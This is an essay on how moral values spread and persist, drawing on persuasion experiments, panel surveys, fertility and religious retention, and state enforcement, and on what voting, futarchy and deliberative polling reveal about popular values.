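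Political advertisements have small effects when researchers survey viewers straight away. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points.

A change of 0.7 points is small, but values also change slowly. At the Middletown rate of 0.04 a year, an evenly split population shifts by only one percentage point a year (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a 0.7-point change would supply most of a year's shift if people kept their new opinion. They often don't, which is a greater obstacle than the small size of the change.

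For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded the Texas governor's campaign to choose at random when and how heavily to advertise in different parts of the state. The campaign spent about $2 million on these advertisements while pollsters interviewed around 1,000 voters a day. The message was highly transmissible but very poorly retained among these voters. The heaviest advertising raised the governor's support by roughly five percentage points, but almost all of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

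Some conversations have longer effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The canvassers talked to people at their doors about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. They listened without judging, and both sides told stories from their own lives. Attitudes towards these groups became more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and the change lasted at least four months. One of the experiments also tested conversations that used arguments without an exchange of stories, and these had no detectable effect.

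These attitudes are closer to values than a preference for one governor over another is, so the result shows that brief contact can sometimes have lasting effects on something people care about. The result fits poorly with the theory that arguments drive moral change. But an argument that persuades one listener in a hundred could matter over several decades, and a doorstep experiment would easily miss an effect that small.

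### Whether people are easily led

The psychologist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect persuasion to be weak. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people evolved to be careful about what they accept, because anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. People compare a message with what they already think, consider the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. They usually reject a message that fails all these tests.

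Mercier thinks much of the nonsense people spread hardly affects how they live. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man turned up with a gun, but almost none of the others acted as if children were in danger. One of them left the restaurant a one-star review. People can repeat a claim or a moral slogan to show whose side they are on.

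In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena and colleagues (2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. Nazi broadcasts encouraged anti-Semitism where it had long been common but discouraged it where it had been rare. This supports Mercier's claim that propaganda mostly works on people who are already inclined to agree.

Children seem to be less protected. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that half a century after the Nazi regime fell, Germans who had grown up under it were still much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. Even here, schooling had the strongest effect in places with a history of anti-Semitism. But a child who hears the same message for years from teachers and youth leaders is in a very different position from an adult who sees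 an advertisement, so evidence about adults may greatly understate how much messages can shape values.

Mercier's argument also works better for facts than for values. A villager who hears that the well is poisoned can ask who saw it happen. If he hears that honour matters more than comfort, he has no similar way to check, and may have to judge the idea by whether he trusts the speaker and whether it fits what he already cares about.

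Messages can also affect moral reactions without persuading anyone. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* confirmed that people condemn a false headline less after seeing it repeatedly. One explanation, from an abstract by Effron and Brady that Lewis (2025) reproduces in *Normalizing*, is that repeatedly hearing the same information about a wrongdoing dulls people's emotions, which can weaken their condemnation. Popularity can have the opposite effect. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, people treat large numbers of likes and shares as a sign that a threat deserves their concern. So a widely shared story about a cruel father might make some readers angrier and leave others used to cruelty. In both cases, readers are reacting to a particular act, and their underlying standards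 may not have changed.

### From shares to holders

If a message converts people at a steady rate, the number who hold its value will settle at the number of converts per month multiplied by the number of months they keep it. Suppose a slogan and a personal story each win 100 converts a month. If people keep the slogan's value for a week and the story's for four months, about 23 people will hold the slogan's value at any time and 400 will hold the story's.

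Such a difference in retention is plausible, given how quickly the effects of the Texas advertisements faded and how long those of the doorstep conversations lasted. The slogan would have to spread about 17 times as widely to make up for it through sharing alone. If each moral-emotional word increases sharing by 13%, that would take more than twenty extra words, far more than most slogans contain. But a slogan might still reach 17 times as many people, because a television campaign can address millions while a canvasser talks to one household at a time.

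What people share is therefore good evidence of which values others will hear about, but it can predict which values they will hold only when the competing values are about equally easy to accept and keep. In that case, a small advantage in sharing could decide which one prevails, just as a 10% difference in notice was enough to change the winner in the model of limited attention. To find out whether obedience and independence are about equally easy to accept and keep, researchers would have to show parents messages promoting each, record which ones they passed on, and a year later ask both the parents and the recipients what they wanted for their children.

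## Parents, births and power as routes for values

Persuasion experiments rarely follow people for more than a few months. Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly for years, can show how often adults change their minds for good. Copying from other adults is only one possible cause of these lasting changes, so their total number is an upper limit on how many copying could have caused.

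### How often adults change for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two explanations for why people change their answers when asked the same question again. They may have updated their views, and the new answer becomes their starting point for the next interview. Or they may have settled views and have departed from them only briefly. The paper used data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of Americans three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their views are settled, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

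One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer at the third interview by chance. 147 people did, so Kiley and Vaisey counted about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. This is probably a little low, because the figure of 129 assumes that nobody really changed. If 37 people had really changed and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147, and lasting changes would make up 1.6% of the sample.

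About 40% of the 183 items showed no sign of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey put the share of people who changed lastingly at under 1% on most items and no more than 5% on any. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then analysed each of the survey's three panels separately with another method, described in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. A model of settled views fitted best in 71% of 536 cases and a model of updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. Updating fitted best in every panel for only three items, all of them habits rather than values: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

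Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change in a handful of private opinions, including whether children should obey or think for themselves. They suggest that having children may change people's views on such questions. For example, a father might give up on strict obedience because of two years with a toddler, rather than by copying someone else's view.

Panels that run longer than four years find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch 2023) used six long-running surveys and found lasting change on most items. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) points out that the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Even if everyone had moved in the same direction, that would shift an evenly split population by about three percentage points, compared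 with ten points at the Middletown rate. In the second paper's own analysis of 609 items from five countries, change during the surveys accounted for, on average, less than 10% of the lasting differences between people.

These methods are better at finding people who change relative to others than at finding a shift that moves everyone equally. Kiley and Vaisey's second test can detect such a shift, though their first can't. In the second test, a model with no updating and no change in the average answer fitted 83% of cases acceptably, so large shifts of that kind were uncommon over four years.

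### New generations and old ones

A society's values can change even if no adult's values do, because people die and younger ones with different values replace them. Suppose adults live for 60 years after growing up, so about one in sixty is replaced each year. If 70% of the newcomers hold a value and 40% of those who die held it, the share of adults who hold it rises by half a percentage point a year (30/60). That is half the Middletown rate for an evenly split population.

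Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared differences between generations with changes within them across 283 variables in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018. The differences between generations were larger for 195 variables, or 69%. Views within generations still became more liberal on 48% of the variables and more conservative on 11%.

The Middletown surveys can't show whether mothers changed their minds about strict obedience or were replaced by mothers who valued it less. Mothers with children at home in 1924 were old or dead by 1978, so the second survey covered different women. In Britain, many people born before the war did change their minds.

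Replacement also doesn't show where young people got their values. They may have copied friends or teachers, heard better arguments, or responded to a safer and richer world. Kiley and Vaisey found 22 items on which updating differed consistently with age, and on most of them it was more common among younger adults. On some, including political outlook and trust in other people, updating disappeared after age 30. If copying decides which values prevail, it probably does so mostly before that age.

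### When adults do change

Gay rights are the clearest exception. All six of Kiley and Vaisey's items on the subject showed lasting change. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. In the basic equation, that rise corresponds to a copying advantage of about 0.086 a year, twice the Middletown figure.

The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013, support for same-sex marriage rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. The younger group gained more percentage points, but the odds of support grew about 2.2-fold in both groups, a rise in log-odds of about 0.08 a year. The basic equation predicts this pattern if supporters have the same copying advantage in both generations and people mostly influence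 others their own age. The pattern would also appear if the same news and public arguments moved everyone.

In a 2013 poll described in the article, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. They had learned something about gay people, which isn't the same as copying a supporter's opinion. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) lists other possible causes, including legalization and a public debate that moved from religion towards civil rights. The change in debate would fit the theory that arguments drive moral change. But legalization also produced a backlash among some residents of states that had not passed such laws themselves.

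Public attention seems to matter too. Kiley and Vaisey found that the rise in support for legal marijuana, which was also quick, came much more from generational replacement. They suggest that people revise their views on only a few issues at a time, because only a few can be prominent.

### How parents can keep a minority value alive

If most values are settled early, parents have an advantage over everyone who comes later. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier modelled this in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). In their model, a share q of adults hold value A and the rest hold B. Parents with value A succeed in passing it on with probability dA, and parents with value B with probability dB. A child whose parents fail copies a randomly chosen adult.

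A child of A parents therefore ends up with A with probability dA + (1 − dA)q. A child of B parents does so with probability (1 − dB)q. Weighting these by the two kinds of family gives the next generation's share:

q[dA + (1 − dA)q] + (1 − q)(1 − dB)q

Subtracting q leaves the change per generation:

Δq = q(1 − q)(dA − dB)

This is the basic equation again, except that the copying advantage is now the difference between the two sets of parents' success. Change is also slow in this model. Even if A parents always succeed and B parents always fail, A rises from 36% to only 59% after one generation and 83% after two. In Middletown, among mothers who chose either independence or strict obedience, the share choosing independence rose from 36% to 82% in 54 years. The family model could match that rise only if one side's parents almost never failed and the other's almost never succeeded.

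Bisin and Verdier then let parents choose how hard to try. Parents want their children to share their values, but teaching takes time and effort. If most people in town hold A anyway, A parents can relax, because a child who ignores them will probably pick it up elsewhere. B parents can't. If the cost of teaching rises with the square of the success rate, the best choices are

dA = kA(1 − q) and dB = kB·q

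where kA and kB measure how much each set of parents cares, relative to the cost. A then stops gaining ground when q = kA/(kA + kB). With kA at 0.6 and kB at 0.4, it settles at 60% of the population. If it starts at 10%, its parents succeed 54% of the time and their rivals only 4%, so its share rises to 14.5% in one generation. Neither value disappears.

This protection also works against a value that spreads more easily outside the home. Suppose that a child who looks beyond the family picks A with probability q + tq(1 − q) instead of q, so t measures how far such children favour A. A replaces B completely only if t is larger than kB. If kA and kB are both 0.4 and t is 0.2, A settles at 71% instead of 50%, and B survives because parents work to pass it on.

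The result depends on minority parents trying harder. Some may give up instead, because friends and teachers constantly undo their work. Parents would then succeed more often the more people agreed with them, and the larger group could take over. A family can avoid this by moving to a neighbourhood of like-minded people, which may be one reason strict religious communities live close together.

### Growth by birth and growth by conversion

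Families of different sizes change the calculation. Suppose that members of a small group have F times as many children as other people, and that a share r of those children stay in the group. If few people join from outside, the group grows relative to the rest when

F·r > 1

A group with 50% more children than its neighbours that keeps 70% of them just manages it, since 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. At that rate it takes about 14 generations to double its share. It also stops growing well short of a majority, because each child who leaves adds to the rest of the population. If those who leave also adopt smaller families, the group's share levels off at

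(F·r − 1)/(F − 1)

which is 10% in this example. If the group kept 90% of its children instead, it would level off at 70%.

The Amish have large families, and most of their children stay Amish. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that they numbered about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, with very few converts. The ratio of Amish to other Americans grew by about 2.6% a year, nearly two-thirds of the Middletown rate. This shows that births can spread a way of life quite fast. But the Amish are still only about 0.1% of Americans, and at this rate they would need about 260 years to become half the population.

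For most American Christians, births have not made up for departures. In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey, 80% of adults said they had been raised Christian, but 22% of all adults had been raised Christian and left, so Christianity had kept about 72% of those raised in it. Christians aged 40 to 59 had 2.2 children on average, compared with 1.8 for non-Christians, a ratio of 1.22. Multiplying that ratio by the share kept gives 0.89, which means Christianity was shrinking relative to the rest of the population despite its larger families. It would have had to keep 82% to maintain its share.

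The simple condition is incomplete for Christians because they are such a large group and because some people join, about one for every six who leave. If all these rates continued, births would raise the Christian share from 62% to 67% over a generation, and switching would then lower it to 51%, a change about three times as large. However, Pew found that the Christian share had been fairly stable since about 2019, so past rates of leaving may be a poor guide to future ones.

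Pew's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) reports that Muslims rose by 1.8 percentage points to 25.6% of the world's population, almost entirely because they were younger and had more children. People with no religion had few children, but their share still rose by 0.9 points to 24.2% because many people left Christianity. In the basic equation, these gains are about 0.010 a year for Islam and 0.005 for having no religion. These averages partly reflect where people live, since a large share of people with no religion are in China, where families have been small for reasons unrelated to unbelief.

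Religious affiliation carries values with it. Bulbulia, Geertz and colleagues (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Religion*, describe religions as packages of beliefs, rituals, goals and moral doctrines. If one part of the package encourages large families, the other parts can spread along with it, whether or not they are catchy or beneficial. Respect for elders, for example, could become more common because the people who teach it also disapprove of contraception.

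### Low fertility

The desire for a small family may spread even though people who hold it have fewer descendants. Suppose that people with this value have 1.5 children on average and everyone else has 2.5. While the value is rare, keeping its share of the population requires 167 holders in the next generation for every 100 children that current holders raise. At least 67 of them must be other people's children who adopt the value, as in the earlier condition for the spread of a harmful trait.

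In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of the Globo television network across Brazil. Globo's soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none, and births fell in places that began to receive the signal, compared with places that hadn't yet. In *Fertility and Modernity* (2022), Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found that small families spread from France earlier to European regions whose languages were closer to French. We would expect both patterns if people were copying a new idea of family life.

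Economists have other explanations for small families. Gary Becker argued that as women's wages rise, a family gives up more income for time spent raising children, and that as education becomes more valuable, parents have fewer children and spend more on each. As child mortality falls, parents also need fewer births to reach the family size they want. On this account, small families benefit the parents, even if they reduce the number of descendants.

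The economic account doesn't easily explain why births in France began to fall before the country industrialized, or the effect of a television signal. The copying account doesn't explain why small families became attractive when they did. The two are compatible, since an idea that suits people's circumstances should be easier to pass on. It is also unclear how many people value small families for their own sake. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans said three or more children was ideal, yet American women were having fewer than two on average. They may value children less than a career or free time, or be unable to afford as many as they want.

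If everyone came to prefer small families, no group with larger families would be left to outgrow the rest, and the preference would be universal in a shrinking population. At 1.5 children per woman, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before.

### Values backed by force

Parents can only try to persuade or train a child, whereas a ruler can imprison people who disagree. Cofnas discusses an objection, made by William Durham and later by Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, that models of cultural evolution leave out this kind of power. In the models, people choose whom or what to copy. If a king can impose a belief on everyone, it can spread whether or not it appeals to them or is useful to them.

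Cofnas accepts the objection for morality, though not for other parts of culture. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that majority coalitions ruled early human bands and deliberately enforced norms that promoted the common good. People tend to enforce norms they believe serve their interests, so which norms prevail depends largely on which faction is stronger. Norms that frustrate many people's natural desires are less stable because they provoke resistance.

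If Cofnas is right, the first moral norms suited most of the people who lived under them, even though those people were not free to choose them. But Boehm's picture of early bands relies heavily on recent foragers, who may have lived differently. A coalition also has to agree on a norm before it can enforce it, and its members may have reached that agreement by copying one another or by arguing. In that case, the coalition's power would explain how far the norm spread but not why its members adopted it.

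Adding enforcement to the basic equation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a value has a copying disadvantage of 0.04 a year, and that schools, courts or missionaries convert a share h of those who don't hold it each year. Its share changes by

dq/dt = (1 − q)(h − 0.04q)

If h is 0.01, the share of the population holding the value settles at 25%. If h is 0.04 or more, everyone eventually holds it, even though its rival is easier to copy. After enforcement stops, the share takes about 55 years to fall from 90% to 50%.

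Germany's division comes close to a test of whether a government can shape people's values, because the armies of 1945 drew the border, so the values of the people on either side didn't determine which system they got. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification, East Germans wanted the state to do much more for people than West Germans did. The difference was shrinking, and they estimated it would take one or two generations to disappear. But the two regions already differed before the war in how they voted and worked, so communist rule may explain only part of the gap.

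Schools can affect values much faster. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied new Chinese politics textbooks that reached different provinces in different years. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's political system and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The researchers surveyed students at an elite university soon afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether their views lasted. Some students may also have given the answers they thought were safe. Laws and police can make people comply with a value they don't hold.

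Conquest, family and conversion have all shaped religion in Latin America. Spain and Portugal imposed Catholicism by force, and parents kept passing it on for centuries after the empires had gone. In a Pew survey published in 2014, 84% of adults in the region said they had been raised Catholic and 9% Protestant, but 69% were Catholic and 19% Protestant when surveyed.

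## What voting measures when values spread by copying

In a democracy, voters have some say over which values schools teach and courts enforce. Kunnas, who proposed the five marks of a replicating value, thinks this rewards values for being contagious. His argument in *What "Vote on Values" Actually Does* runs:

1. Values are replicators, which pass from mind to mind.
2. A vote on values therefore records which of them have spread furthest.
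3. The values that spread best differ from the ones that help a society last.
4. So voting on values selects for ease of spread, whatever that does to the society.

Kunnas judges a value's fit by how well it serves the group over centuries, and gives it no credit for making its holders content. He compares asking citizens to vote on a civilization's aims to asking cells to vote on how an organ should work. But citizens, unlike cells, have lives that can go well or badly for them, so the comparison assumes that the civilization matters more than the people in it.

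### What a vote counts

At most, only some values are replicators. People also learn values through reward and punishment, rebuild them from what they see, and sometimes adopt them because of an argument. Most voters arrive at the polling station with values they have held for a long time. In panel surveys, very few adults change their minds for good over several years, and the effects of campaign advertising mostly fade within weeks. These findings count against Kunnas's claim that an election shows which value "colonized the most hosts during the campaign season".

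A vote also counts how many people hold a value, not how easily it spreads. If the mothers of Middletown had voted between strict obedience and independence in 1924, obedience would have won by 45% to 25% on the survey's figures, even though independence was rising. In the earlier model of retention, the value people kept longer became far more common than the more easily transmitted one, so it would win a vote by a wide margin. Votes reflect transmissibility, but also retention, upbringing, past enforcement and luck.

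Voters usually choose a candidate or a law rather than a single value, and they choose partly based on what they expect that candidate or law to do. Two voters who care equally about poor tenants might vote opposite ways on rent control because one thinks it will hurt those tenants and the other thinks it will help.

### Whether popular values are bad for society

Values can spread without being beneficial. In models, a harmful trait can become common, and a preference for small families may have spread even though it leaves its holders with fewer descendants. Kunnas makes the stronger claim that spread and benefit are "anti-correlated", so that the qualities that win elections tend to be the ones that damage a civilization.

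His evidence is a table of five qualities: being simple, being emotionally arousing, being part of people's identity, favouring the present over the future, and appealing to a majority. He rates all five as good for winning votes, but only three as bad for civilization. He rates the other two as variable and irrelevant for civilization, and gives no measurements for any of the five.

Two of these qualities don't depend on copying. Kunnas says that equality appeals to most people because most people are below the top, and that benefits now are more attractive than benefits later. Someone who votes for redistribution because she would gain from it isn't copying her neighbours. If the policy harms the country in fifty years, the conflict is between what fits her interests and what fits the country's long-term interests.

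Kunnas also cites six case studies by a researcher named Lerer, including Prohibition, Swedish rent control, Berlin's rent cap, Argentina's rental law and American "three strikes" sentencing. They are meant to show that bad laws last because the benefits arrive before the next election and the harms come decades later, voters can't easily trace the harms to the law, and failed laws are seldom removed. These are reasonable explanations of how a bad law could survive, but a list of laws chosen as failures can't show how often popular laws fail. Several of these laws were also repealed, struck down or weakened. Americans ended Prohibition in 1933, Californians voted to soften their three-strikes law in 2012, Germany's constitutional court struck down the Berlin rent cap in 2021, and Argentina scrapped its rental law in 2023.

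To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to measure how easily many values spread, including ones that never caught on, and compare this with how well the societies that adopted them did. Suppose that half of all values are catchy and half are good for society, with no connection between the two, and that values with neither quality die out. That leaves three equally common kinds: catchy and good, catchy and bad, and dull and good. All the surviving dull values are good but only half of the catchy ones are, so anyone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that catchiness goes with harm.

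However, Curry and colleagues found almost universal approval of values such as loyalty, fairness and respect for property, which plausibly help societies hold together. How widely a value spreads should match its benefits most closely when people can see the results, as Hanson notes about fishing in a post republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. Few values have results as easy to see as a catch of fish. This is a good reason to doubt that popular values are beneficial, but not a reason to think they are harmful.

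### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's own proposal for fixing democracy, which he calls futarchy, keeps the vote on values. *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which could combine GDP with things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Under the basic rule, a proposal would become law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare.

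The market works by comparing two prices. Suppose the government is considering a new tax, and traders can buy an asset that will pay out according to measured welfare in ten years. In one market, trades count only if the tax passes, and in the other only if it doesn't. If the asset costs 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, traders expect the tax to help, so the tax becomes law and the government refunds all trades in the second market. Traders can profit from knowing something others don't, while people who know nothing lose money and eventually stop trading.

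Hanson points to cases where betting has beaten the alternatives, such as racetrack odds against racing experts and election markets against polls. Those bets settle within hours or months, but many policies take decades to show their effects. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he replies that any system for judging policies by their long-term results has to estimate those results somehow. A critic also warned that people would game whatever measure the government adopted. Hanson answers that politicians already chase votes, which are also a measure.

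Kunnas objects that futarchy would pursue whatever values had spread, only more efficiently. Hanson accepts that it would do nothing to improve those values. He writes that the vote on values "stays the same as today" and that a reform doesn't have to solve every problem as long as it makes none of them worse.

Whether futarchy would make things worse depends on how good voters' aims are. Suppose that fully achieving a good aim is worth 10 and fully achieving a bad one is worth −10, and that futarchy achieves 80% of whatever voters choose, compared with 50% now. If voters choose the good aim 60% of the time, the expected result improves from 1 to 1.6. If they choose it 40% of the time, the result falls from −1 to −1.6. If they choose it half the time, the expected result is 0 under either system. So when the stakes are equal on both sides, Kunnas needs his stronger claim, because futarchy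 would do no harm on average if popular values were merely unrelated to what helps a society last.

Another objection is that people can't vote on values and bet on beliefs separately if the two are mixed together. Schamberger (2021) reports in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that the political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann found that drawing a sharp line between questions of fact and questions of value isn't feasible in practice. Under futarchy, people who disagreed about whether unemployment is bad in itself or only because it makes people poor would also disagree about whether to include it in the welfare measure.

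### Why the alternatives also need converts

Hanson has since become less hopeful. Worried about cultural drift, he had wanted to tie futarchy to long-term goals that people treat as sacred, such as colonizing space, so that the markets would choose policies that help a culture survive. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, he concedes that this wouldn't be enough, because people denounce market estimates that conflict with their shared morals. He offers thin evidence for this, citing the agreement of five chatbots and his experience with the Policy Analysis Market, a planned American market in bets on the Middle East that officials cancelled in 2003 after an outcry. But the concession is plausible, because a government that needs public support can't keep adopting policies the public finds immoral.

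He now answers that cultural elites must come to look more favourably on what he calls "Social Darwinist" values, meaning those that help a culture survive and grow. Kunnas replies that this only moves the competition between values to the elites, who will adopt whichever values spread best among them.

Kunnas would instead derive society's goal from physics. He proposes that society should keep generating organized complexity for as long as possible, and he says engineers could check a policy against that goal much as they check the load on a bridge. But engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without settling whether the town should build it. Similarly, physics might one day show which kinds of society last longest, but if a brutal empire turned out to be one of them, people would still have to decide whether they wanted to live in it.

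People would also have to accept the goal before anyone could act on it. Kunnas expects crises, competition or constitutional change to bring it about rather than ordinary persuasion, but someone has to write the constitution and enough people have to obey it. If people accept values only by copying them from others, then those who accept his value have only copied it too. But if his readers can accept it because of his reasons, voters can also accept other values for reasons, and his account of voting is incomplete.

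His model for a good constraint is the Swiss debt brake, a constitutional rule that limits government borrowing. He says giving things up for the future has "built-in minority appeal", yet about 85% of Swiss voters approved the debt brake in a 2001 referendum.

### How copying affects majority judgement

Some philosophers defend voting because large groups can be wiser than their members. Their argument assumes that values can be right or wrong, which many people deny, and it relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem applies when voters choose between two options, each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one, and they judge independently and vote honestly. Under these conditions, the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. In Schamberger's example, 600 voters are each right 55% of the time, and their majority is right more than 99% of the time.

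Copying can remove most of this benefit. With 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Suppose instead that they all copy one of five independent sources, such as a newspaper or a preacher, and that each source is right 55% of the time and has 20 or 21 followers. Any three sources then outvote the other two, so there are really only five votes. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

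10(0.55³)(0.45²) + 5(0.55⁴)(0.45) + 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.59

Adding more followers doesn't help. A million people who copied five sources in equal numbers would also be right 59% of the time.

The theorem can still hold when voters influence each other somewhat, but a single source with a large following can make the majority less reliable. If 21 of the 101 voters follow one source and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right only about 58% of the time. In a very large electorate, independent voters who are right 55% of the time favor the right option by ten points. A source that controls more than about 9% of all votes can cancel that lead, so the result depends on whether the source is right.

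When voters are wrong more often than right, larger groups do worse, and copying makes the result less bad:

| How 101 people vote | Majority is right if each judgement is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each judgement is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 84% | 16% |
| 21 follow one source, 80 judge independently | 58% | 42% |
| All follow one of five sources | 59% | 41% |
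| All follow the same source | 55% | 45% |

Copying can also help if people choose good sources. Five sources that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 94% of the time. With values, though, people disagree about which sources are good.

In these examples, neither option is catchier than the other. If the wrong value has a copying advantage of 0.04 a year, the Middletown rate, a 55% majority for the right value becomes a minority in about five years. Neutral copying between random people in a large population hardly changes the shares.

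Schamberger doubts that the theorem applies to real politics. If there are moral facts that hold everywhere and legislators meet the theorem's conditions, democracies should nearly always reach the same decisions, but they disagree about euthanasia, drugs, welfare and much else. One reply is that the right policy depends on local circumstances. To test this, Schamberger imagines British and American legislators settling permanently in each other's countries and swapping seats for some years. He expects that they would change their new countries' laws a great deal, which suggests that circumstances explain only part of the disagreement.

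Copying could explain some of the disagreement between countries. Suppose voters in each country copied their answers to a yes-or-no question from five independent sources, each right 55% of the time, and the countries shared no sources. Two countries would then agree only about 52% of the time. If each country instead had 600 voters who judged independently and were each right 55% of the time, the two would agree 98% of the time. So disagreement between countries doesn't show that individual voters are bad judges. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the countries may have copied one another.

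### Voting as a fair way to disagree

Many people defend democracy without claiming that majorities are right. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes a tradition that values democracy because it transfers power peacefully and protects people's rights. On this view, elections don't need to express any meaningful will of the people. If two groups want different things and neither can persuade the other, voting is still better than fighting.

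Another defence is that voting is fair. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority decision gives each person's view the most weight it can have while giving everyone's equal weight. A coin toss also treats everyone alike, but it ignores what they want. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of vote break a tie.

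The fairness of voting is a good answer to Kunnas if his complaint is that votes don't find the best values, because a fair procedure needn't find them. A woman outvoted on euthanasia can think the majority is wrong and still accept the law, because she knows her vote counted as much as anyone's. Fairness is a weaker answer if the outcome would destroy the society or strip some people of their rights. To protect people's rights, most democracies prevent an ordinary majority from removing some of them.

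Copying is also a problem for fairness, for a different reason. In the example of the five sources, everyone has one vote, but whoever runs a source effectively has 20. So a defender of fair procedures has reason to care who owns the television stations and what social media feeds promote, even if they have no view about which values are right.

### Institutions that shape what people want

Kunnas and his critics mostly treat a vote as a measure of values people already have. Several scholars have pointed out that laws and institutions help produce those values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that what people want depends partly on existing laws, including who already owns what, so a government can't stay neutral by giving people what they want. The economist Samuel Bowles made a similar argument about markets and other economic institutions in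 *Endogenous Preferences* (1998).

In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A common interpretation is that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service parents could buy, although the researchers did not record what parents valued.

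Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson (2019) modelled the same kind of feedback for democracy in *Democratic Values and Institutions*. People with democratic values are more willing to defend democratic institutions, and those institutions affect how many people in the next generation hold democratic values. Two countries that start out only slightly different can therefore end up with very different values and institutions.

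A vote can create later support for its own result. Suppose 51% of people hold a value and win an election, and schools then convert 1% of the holdouts each year. After 20 years, 60% hold the value, even if it is no easier to copy than its rivals. This makes it harder to use election results to measure how easily a value spreads. It also gives a reply to Kunnas's pessimism, since good institutions chosen by voters may later improve people's values, though bad ones may worsen them.

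### What happens when voters deliberate

If catchy values win because people don't think much about them, giving people time and balanced information should weaken those values. Deliberative polling comes close to testing this. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these events, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They received briefing papers that experts on different sides had checked. They talked in groups of about 13 with trained moderators and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Before and after the event, they rated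 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Another 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

Among Republicans, support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved away from some of the most ambitious proposals for redistribution. The parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Opinions in the comparison group hardly changed.

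Most of the change in participants' policy opinions didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 divisive items into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, but ten months later they were only 0.34 points left of where they had started. On the economy, they moved 0.53 points to the right, and almost all of that shift was later gone. Relative to the comparison group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to have disappeared.

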